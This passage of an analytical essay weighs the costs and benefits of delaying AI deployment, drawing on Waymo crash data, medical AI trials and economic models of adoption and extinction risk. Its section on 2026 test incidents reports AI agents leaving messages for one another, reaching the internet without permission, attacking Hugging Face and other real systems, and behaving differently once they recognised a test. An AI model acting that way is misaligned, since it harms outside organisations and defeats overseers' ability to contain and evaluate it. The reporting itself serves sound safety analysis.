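On these assumptions, a month's delay would lead to between 10 and 53 more crashes that injure someone. The number also depends on the city, since at Waymo's rates a million miles prevents six injury crashes in San Francisco but only 1.4 in Phoenix. If less than 18 percent of the new miles replaced human driving, the expansion would cause more injury crashes than it prevented.

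The loss from a delay depends most on how much the cars would have driven. If driverless cars did 1 percent of all American driving, a month's delay at the same rates would result in about 8,000 more injury crashes. That share is nearly 2.7 billion miles a month, almost 160 times Waymo's monthly mileage in spring 2026. Nobody had enough cars for that, so it would be wrong to attribute those 8,000 crashes to delaying Waymo's expansion.

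The harm that extra testing prevents could also change the answer. Waymo's cars would have about 11 injury crashes over 17 million miles. If a month of extra testing could eliminate 40 percent of these, which is a lot to expect, and Waymo would otherwise have taken a year to fix the faults behind them, the delay would prevent about as many crashes over the year as it caused.

#### The freeway pauses

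California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Three had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities. It had done the same after similar incidents in May and gradually brought the rides back from late July. The company says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Carscoops reported that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by November 30 and had no fix yet for one of them.

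The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to estimate what was lost during the freeway pauses. Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, so the public kept most of the benefit. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

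#### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Before such data existed, the research institute RAND modeled how many lives might be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes the work, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in full as *The Enemy of Good*. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they do 80 percent of all driving. In this scenario, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070.

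In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80 percent of driving after only 30 years. The faster adoption recovers some of the lost benefit, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of about 2,200 for each month of delay.

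Kalra and Groves compared early and late release of self-driving cars in 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives over the long term in every one. The result depends partly on their assumption that the cars improve faster the more they drive. With early release, the cars are nearly perfect five years before anyone could buy one under late release. The late-release policy is also extreme, so the comparison is of little use for judging whether a few more months of testing would be worthwhile. Actual use has grown far more slowly than in the early-release case. Waymo's spring 2026 mileage was less than 0.01 percent of American driving.

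RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, and she did not argue for releasing the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Releasing a product too early can therefore also delay its benefits. Jonathan Adkins heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices. In its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people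 have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

### Medical trials

MASAI, a Swedish study that is one of the largest randomised trials of medical AI, assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI rated each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent of women, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

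A country that screened 100,000 women a month would therefore find about 140 more cancers each month with the AI. Without it, many of these women would still be diagnosed later, from symptoms or at their next screening. For them, a month's delay in introducing the AI means a later diagnosis, which may or may not make the cancer harder to treat. Others of these extra cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment.

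Cancers found between screenings tend to be more dangerous. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference of about 20 per 100,000 that could be due to chance. The trial showed that using AI was not meaningfully worse, but it has not shown that screening with AI saves lives.

A trial published in 2024 tested whether AI warnings could reduce deaths among about 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. AI examined recordings of the heart's electrical activity and, for a randomly chosen group, warned doctors about patients at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients whose doctors could receive warnings had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. At that rate, about seven more people would die for every 1,000 patients treated before a hospital installed the system. But the true effect could plausibly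 have been anything from almost nothing to a 30 percent reduction in deaths.

Better tools can still go unused. In TRICORDER, a British trial that reported its first results in 2025, researchers gave AI stethoscopes to 96 of 205 general practices. Patients examined with one were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients elsewhere. But doctors chose whom to examine, and the practices with stethoscopes did not diagnose significantly more heart failure across all their patients. After a year, about 70 percent of those practices used the stethoscopes rarely or not at all.

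Some tools also work less well in hospitals than their developers expect. Epic, a hospital records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Patients would have lost little if that tool had come out later.

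Even strong results can take a long time to spread. MASAI tested one AI system in one country, and it saved radiologists' time largely by dropping the second reading. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they would not save time this way. In 2025 Britain announced its own trial of AI in its national screening programme, with nearly 700,000 women. If the Swedish results hold there, the wait will have delayed some women's diagnoses, but if they don't, the trial will have kept the health service from making an expensive mistake.

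### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

A survey of scientists gives a rough estimate of the research time lost to delay. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 637 scientists in the United States and Britain said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, each scientist would lose about 30 hours if AI arrived a month later. The scientists estimated the savings themselves, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. The paper also reports that scientists spend substantial time checking what AI produces.

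Hours saved do not translate directly into discoveries. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI helps less in the laboratory. In Gamble's interview *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well.

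Imagine a research group that can develop ten hypotheses a month but test only four. An AI assistant that doubles the number of hypotheses gives the group ten more untested ones each month and no more results. If the assistant arrived a month late, the group would lose almost nothing. It would lose more if the assistant could also pick out the best ideas. Suppose one in four of the group's tests now succeeds, and better choices would raise that to two in four. The group would then lose one successful test for each month of delay.

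The group can usually run that test later, but the people the discovery would have helped may not be able to wait. If the discovery leads to a drug that saves 1,200 lives a year, getting it to patients a month later means 100 more deaths. Those deaths could come ten years after the delay that caused them. If the drug would have had to wait just as long for a place in a clinical trial anyway, the delay causes no extra deaths.

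OpenAI's own research supports the same caution. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji examined more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Almost all the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the paper notes that speeding up some tasks may have little effect on scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

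### How much of the delay comes from caution

There is no evidence in any of these cases that a developer was waiting for a rival. A regulator restricted Waymo's cars, British health officials wanted more evidence on breast screening, and many scientists had more hypotheses than they could test. The losses may be large, but faster releases by AI developers would recover only some of them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI's abilities improve. They expect AI to be transformative, but doubt that it will simply override these human and organisational limits. Kapoor and Narayanan make the case at greater length in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, where they argue that AI adoption in safety-critical fields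 lags decades behind invention, partly because people need to make sure the technology is safe.

*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) recounts an example from medicine. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to find a drug from three years to one, and trials take seven. Patients then wait eight years instead of ten. Redesigning the trials to take five years would shorten the wait by another two years, far more than getting the AI a month sooner would.

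Slow adoption doesn't by itself make a delay harmless, because releasing AI sooner also starts the organisational change sooner. A hospital can't fully train its staff on a tool it doesn't have, or find out which parts of its routine the tool disrupts. If these adjustments take 18 months after release, delaying the release by three months also delays the benefits by three months.

A delay is harmless only when something else would have held the hospital up anyway. If *R* is the month of release, *a* is the number of months the hospital needs with the tool before it can use it properly, and *o* is the month when its other preparations are finished, useful work begins at the later of

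*R* + *a* and *o*

If the tool is ready in month 18 (*a* = 18) but the hospital can't use it until a new record system is ready in month 24 (*o* = 24), the developer could release the tool up to six months late without patients losing any benefits. If the record system were ready in month 12, patients would lose a month of benefits for every month of delay.

Waymo's expansion gives the reply some support. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. In San Francisco, Waymo started two years later with about the same mileage and reached 13.5 million in its third year. It may have expanded faster there because it had learned how to run a taxi service in Phoenix, in which case an earlier start in Phoenix would have benefited both cities. But its technology had also improved, which would have helped in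 San Francisco even if Waymo had learned nothing from its customers in Phoenix.

The British stethoscopes are a counterexample. Most practices had the device for a year and still didn't use it routinely, so giving it to them a year earlier would probably have achieved little unless someone had also worked out why they stopped using it.

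## Whether harms are discovered by deploying or by waiting

Releasing an AI tool early gives people more time to adapt to it and may reveal its faults sooner. If those faults show up only in use, delay loses information as well as benefits, but the same delay may be close to the efficiency benchmark if testing and time would reveal them anyway. People who agree on how fast a company moves and how bad the harms would be can therefore still disagree about whether it is too cautious.

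### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors that can go back to the old technology then do so, and the others are stuck with the damage. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at the same average rate whether one sector or all of them have switched, so society learns just as fast by waiting.

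Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster lies ahead. That is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the example also includes lesser disasters. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one lowers the chance that one lies ahead. The chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

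Let *N* be a sector's yearly output with the new technology and *O* its output with the old one. The sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *pλη*[*O*/(*r* − *k*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *g*)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output. On the right, *p* is the chance that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would then strike, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector would lose, which is all the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Damage is *δ* times the new technology's output, *r* is the discount rate, and *k* and *g* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

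In the example, *r* is 4 percent, *k* is 2 percent and *η* is a half, while *δ* ranges from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. The two technologies start out equally good. Solving the condition for each sector gives the share that should have switched if no disaster has happened:

| Years since the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
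| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Gradual adoption is best because the safest sectors can switch while the others wait for more evidence. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly for most of the adoption period. The first sectors should switch to it after about nine years instead of 18, since it soon outperforms the old technology, but the last sector should wait about 59 years instead of 43.

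Damage grows as the technology improves. For example, software that writes better also writes better disinformation. At a discount rate *r* of 4 percent, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at rate *g* forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) today, which is $71 if *g* is 2.6 percent and $500 if it is 3.8 percent. The loss from being stuck with the faster-growing technology is therefore about seven times as large, but a year's delay still forgoes only a year's extra output.

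This result depends on the damage being permanent. If stuck sectors could get out after 20 years, the same loss would be worth $17 at the lower growth rate and $20 at the higher one. The last sector should then switch after about 15 years with the faster technology and 25 with the slower one, so faster growth would again favor faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output.

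The waiting times are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often an AI disaster would trap a sector or how much damage it would do. The example is more useful for showing that a slow pace is justified only if the damage would be severe and hard to undo, and if knowledge would arrive whether or not anyone used the technology.

In a second illustration, firms count only part of the damage, the square root of *δ*, so a firm in the most dangerous sector counts 2.2 instead of 5. The switch is then complete in all sectors about 13 years too early with the slower technology and 19 years too early with the faster one. A uniform tax on using the technology would delay the sectors but could not change the order in which they switch, and those most dangerous to society may be among the first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until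 the chance of a disaster has fallen, and leaving the others free to use it.

### If knowledge comes from use

In Gans's 2025 study, people discover a technology's harm only by using it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country is considering an AI tutor for its schools. If every school used it, it would bring *b* = $1 billion in benefits a year. There is a chance *m* that it makes pupils learn less, which would do *d* = $4 billion of damage a year. The government plans for two years, and a dollar next year is worth *D* = 0.9 of a dollar now.

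If the government could learn nothing, it should adopt the tutor only when *b* is greater than *md*, or when the chance of harm is below 25 percent.

Now suppose that using the tutor in every school for a year would show whether it is harmful, and that schools could then drop it. The first year is worth *b* − *md*. The second is worth *b* if the tutor is safe and nothing otherwise, so the total is

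*b* − *md* + *D*(1 − *m*)*b*

This is positive when *m* is below (1 + *D*)*b*/(*d* + *Db*), or about 39 percent. (The Gans draft of January 2024 has *d* − *Db* in the denominator, which does not follow from the draft's own payoffs and would put the cutoff at 61 percent.) At a 30 percent chance of harm, the country expects to lose $200 million in the first year. The 70 percent chance of a good second year adds $630 million, for an expected gain of $430 million over the two years.

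The answer changes if schools cannot go back, perhaps because they have dismissed teachers and rewritten their courses. Let *x* be the share of schools that use the tutor in the first year. Gans assumes that if it is harmful, the chance of noticing is also *x*. If nobody notices any harm, the remaining schools adopt it in the second year. The total is then

(*x* + *D*)(*b* − *md*) + *Dmx*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*)

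The first term is the country's expected value if it learns nothing. The second is the value of a timely warning. A warning comes with probability *mx*, and it spares the fraction 1 − *x* of schools that have not yet adopted the tutor. The second term is therefore zero if no school adopts the tutor in the first year, because there is no warning, or if every school does, because the warning comes too late to help anyone.

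At a 20 percent chance of harm, the total is highest, at $434 million, when about 69 percent of schools start in the first year. If they all start at once, it is $380 million. At 30 percent, even the best choice of *x* loses $65 million, so the country should never adopt the tutor. Between 25 and about 29 percent, 40 to 50 percent of schools should start in the first year even though the expected harm that year exceeds the expected benefit, because the country may learn whether the tutor is harmful.

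Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests find harm without anyone adopting the product. Suppose a year of tests would catch half of all harmful tutors. The best share of schools in the first year would then be:

| Chance of harm | Learning from use, schools can go back | Learning from use, schools cannot go back | Learning from tests, schools can go back | Learning from tests, schools cannot go back |
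|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | 69% | All | None until tested |
| 30% | All | None, ever | None until tested | None until tested |

If the product has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, the right choice could be to release it to every school at once, to hold it back until it passes its tests, or never to release it. The choice depends on how people would discover the harm and whether they could reverse the release. A regulator and a developer could both reason correctly and still want opposite things because they disagree about what the tests can find.

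In this example, the ability to go back raises the value of the tutor by about $490 million at a 20 percent chance of harm and by $430 million at 30 percent, so a country could reasonably spend a large sum on keeping its teachers and old courses for another year. Reducing the damage would help even more. If better exams and extra tuition halved it to $2 billion, the tutor would be worth adopting at any chance of harm below 50 percent, even if using it revealed nothing about its harms.

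### Trials that are small enough to stop

Gans's model may undervalue small trials because it assumes that learning is proportional to use. Under that assumption, a trial of a harmful AI tutor in 5 percent of schools would reveal the harm only 5 percent of the time. But in a large country, 5 percent of schools could be a thousand schools, and comparing their exam results with those of similar schools might be enough to show whether the tutor is harmful.

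Suppose such a trial would catch a harmful tutor 80 percent of the time. If the chance of harm is 30 percent, the tutor would be worth $426 million with the trial, even if the trial schools could never stop using it. That is almost as much as the $430 million from putting it in every school and being free to withdraw it. If the chance of harm is 20 percent, the tutor would be worth $600 million with the trial, compared with $434 million from starting with 69 percent of schools.

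Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for small experiments rather than a pause or immediate full adoption, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a similar policy in two stages. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test, then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this to a tax because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

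Small trials reveal some harms better than others. They can show that a scanning tool misses tumours, because each patient's result hardly depends on how many others have been scanned. School grades may mean little to employers if nearly all pupils use AI to write their essays, but a trial in a few schools would not show this, because employers can still trust grades when only a few pupils use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, names disruption to education, misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

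Waiting reveals little about harms like these unless someone studies them in the meantime, and wider use does not always reveal more. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn about misuse or might increase the danger, and they leave that question to later work. Even when a trial is worth running, a developer might wait for a rival to run it and share the results for free.

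### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Some harms can be discovered only by deploying a system and then waiting. If a scanning tool overlooks small tumours, doctors may find out only a year or two later, when the patients fall ill. Using the tool in more hospitals would give doctors more cases to study, but they would still have to wait for the tumours to grow.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by deploying with learning by waiting. In each period, a firm chooses how widely to deploy a technology or how far to develop it. It can stop expanding but cannot go back. The regulator knows no more than the firm and may know less, and the firm may care less about harm than society does.

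The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A regulator might allow a scanning tool in ten hospitals in its first quarter and a hundred in its second, then hold it there until follow-up results come in. The regulator would raise the cap if the results were good and freeze it if they were bad. Below the cap, the firm could choose its own pace and would pay no tax.

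The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If an eager firm knows nothing more than the regulator, it expands up to the cap, and society gets the regulator's choice. If the firm stays below the cap, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something useful by waiting. Since the firm is at least as eager as society, society should want that restraint too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is. They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is limited, every other policy with the same guarantee would sometimes give the regulator reason to abandon it halfway.

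The proof assumes that the firm never has a private reason to be more cautious than society. The developer of the hypothetical diagnostic tool has one, because it would receive 10 percent of the benefit and pay for 80 percent of the harm. It might sell to only three hospitals when the cap is ten, even if its own results were excellent. Raising the cap to a thousand would not change its decision, and a regulator that took the slow start as a bad sign might wrongly keep the cap low.

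A speed limit can therefore prevent hasty deployment, but it cannot make an overly cautious developer deploy more. It would suit a developer racing to release a frontier model better than one that fears lawsuits or is waiting for a rival to go first. It could also be too strict for a hosted tool that the developer can switch off, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that no expansion can be reversed. They do not specify who should set the limits or how to enforce them.

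### What tests revealed in 2026

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling it up. In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested had entered real systems outside the tests. These incidents are evidence about how much and how quickly developers learn before release.

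| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Mainly July 8–13 | July 19–20 |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | The earliest in April | July 24 |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January | August |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warning signs that appeared well before the attack. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the company restarted its tests after making repairs. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

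Anthropic began looking for similar cases only after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started a review on July 23 and found three incidents the next day among about 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. The review had also missed some runs. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. By then, the model involved was an older one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

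These dates fit neither model of learning very well. The January incident happened during a test, so Anthropic had the evidence, but nobody found it for seven months, until another company's disclosure prompted a search. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the rate at which society learns depends on whether developers read their records and publish what they find, so it is not a fixed property of the technology. Six more months of testing would have been of little use to a company that did not examine the results.

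Anthropic says its audits before release also failed to predict that its models could act this badly. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real.

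Both companies learned things from the incidents that they can now test for. OpenAI learned that its agents behaved worst when given a lot of time on tasks that seemed impossible. Anthropic built a simulated version of one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original, took a seriously harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to predict their real-world behaviour. Any laboratory test has this weakness if the model can tell it is being tested.

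The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the incidents do not show that its customers faced the same danger. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Ordinary deployment might never have revealed the problem, so releasing the models sooner would not have been a reliable way to find it.

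Gans treats learning without adoption as harmless to outsiders, as do Acemoglu and Lensman, but in these cases it was not. The cause was not always a faulty barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Testing the model without internet access would have protected outsiders, but the institute would have learned less about what the model does when it has access.

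## How disputed catastrophic risk changes the best pace

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can break into real systems, but not how likely AI is to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Well-informed people put that chance anywhere from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. This dispute hardly changes how fast to deploy a tool that reads hospital scans, but it matters for the most advanced models, because delaying them by a month could lead to deaths they would have prevented but might also avert a disaster that would kill everyone.

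### How much danger faster growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure he made up for illustration. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10 percent, so it is worth using.

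As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People then stop after 40 years, when they consume 55 times as much as today and have run a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If *γ* is 2, they stop after 4.5 years, with 57 percent more consumption and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption and the AI still adds only 10 percent.

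Jones also considers a risk that people run only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Benefit of AI | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Instant, unlimited wealth | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Instant, unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

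Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk when *γ* is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. In Jones's figures, people today are already at six-sevenths of that ceiling. Unlimited wealth would add the last seventh, but ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would in time deliver half of that gain anyway. The other half, one-fourteenth of the ceiling, is the 7.1 percent in the table.

Longer lives have no such ceiling. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, people's expected future, after discounting, would be a third longer. That alone would justify a 25 percent risk of extinction, since a three-quarters chance of a future four-thirds as long has the same expected length as the original.

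In Jones's model, people who care about distant generations accept less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, those who hardly discount the future accept a risk of more than 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones warns that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk in all these cases.

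Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at far lower limits. With growth of 30 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent and *γ* at 1.5, they would accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (The text of their April 2026 version has 0.0028 percent, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.)

Most of the gap comes from how good they assume life already is. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, as if someone could live on roughly a dollar a year. At that ratio, people already have more than 99 percent of the well-being that consumption could ever give them. At 50 times the minimum, which is more believable, the same formula would put the limit at about 9 percent, so the 0.28 percent is probably too strict.

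### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of wealth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than people, and asks when launching it would be best for those already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. If the AI could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400. With *P* as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

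(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *P* below about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Comparing a launch today with never launching is wrong if waiting makes the launch safer. A patient with a fatal disease might accept an operation that kills nine patients in ten, but not if a much safer one will be available in a few years. Launching at a 90 percent chance of catastrophe would give people 140 more years of life on average. If five years of safety work could reduce the chance to 50 percent, waiting would give them about 620, even though 12 percent would die in the meantime under Bostrom's assumptions.

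### What one more month has to achieve

About 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 0.06 percent of the world's population each month. They would miss the longer lives that a successful launch might bring. If the launch happens now, everyone alive has a chance of 1 − *P* of getting a longer life. If it happens next month, 0.06 percent of them will have died, but the rest have a better chance. Leaving discounting aside, the delay saves more than it costs if it lowers *P* by more than about

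0.06 × (1 − *P*) percentage points

If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least about 0.05 percentage points. If the chance is 90 percent, a reduction of 0.006 points is enough, because the people who die during the delay would probably have died in a catastrophe if AI had been launched without it.

Bostrom uses a death rate of one in 40 a year, or 0.21 percent a month, which gives the right life expectancy but more than triples the number of deaths in the near future. In his model, the best length of delay in years is

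ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)] / *r*

where *p* is today's chance of catastrophe, *m* is the yearly death rate now and *n* the rate after a successful launch, here 1 in 1,400. The rate at which safety work reduces the danger is *r*. If the formula gives a negative number, the launch should happen at once.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Danger falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
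|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, while very slow progress can make waiting pointless. The results are also sensitive to the death rate. If the danger starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom would launch after about three years, with a 10 percent risk remaining. At the actual death rate of 0.06 percent a month, it would be better to wait more than eight years, until the risk was about 3 percent. The best wait is somewhere between the two, because over a delay that long, people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

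In Jones's model, the choice is whether to use AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Delay also postpones any improvement in the quality of life. Suppose people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and a successful launch would make life twice as good as well as longer. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's delay would then have to lower the chance by 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.05. If life would be longer but no better, discounting favors waiting, because most of the extra years are too far off to be worth a 20 percent risk. People should then wait even if the danger were not falling.

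A more general test covers all these costs. Let *c* be the share of everything at stake that a month's delay loses, and *f* the fraction of the danger that the month removes. Waiting pays if *fP* > *c*(1 − *P*), which means that *P* must be above *c*/(*c* + *f*):

| Danger removed by a month's delay | Delay loses 0.06% of what is at stake | Loses 0.2% | Loses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait if *P* is above 0.6% | 2% | 9% |
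| 1% | 6% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 67% | 91% |

Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent can still disagree about whether to wait. If a month's work removes a hundredth of that risk, someone who counts only deaths should wait, but someone who thinks each month of delay also loses 1 percent of an enormous gain should not.

### Moving fast, then pausing

A month's delay may also improve safety more at some times than at others. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have the finished system, because they can then test it directly and use its abilities in their research. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

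The advice treats development and deployment differently, so it fits neither a general slowdown nor a race to release. It also requires a developer that can stop at the last moment. A leader could use up its lead to pause, but Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart. He warns that a government-imposed pause could come too early, drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Chips and methods would also keep improving during the pause, so development might leap ahead when it ended.

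Better medicine could make a longer pause acceptable. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower total risk of death than they would face in ten years at today's rates. Deploying medical AI quickly could therefore reduce the harm from holding back a dangerous model, as long as the medical tools did not need that model.

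The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom expects an earlier launch to suit them better. A pace that maximises the total benefit could still deny many of them their only chance to benefit, or expose healthy young people to a risk they would never choose.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom adds in a footnote that *P* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. Critics have focused on this. In the simple calculation, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is as good as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is better than the gamble in one respect, because some people would be sure to survive and could have children.

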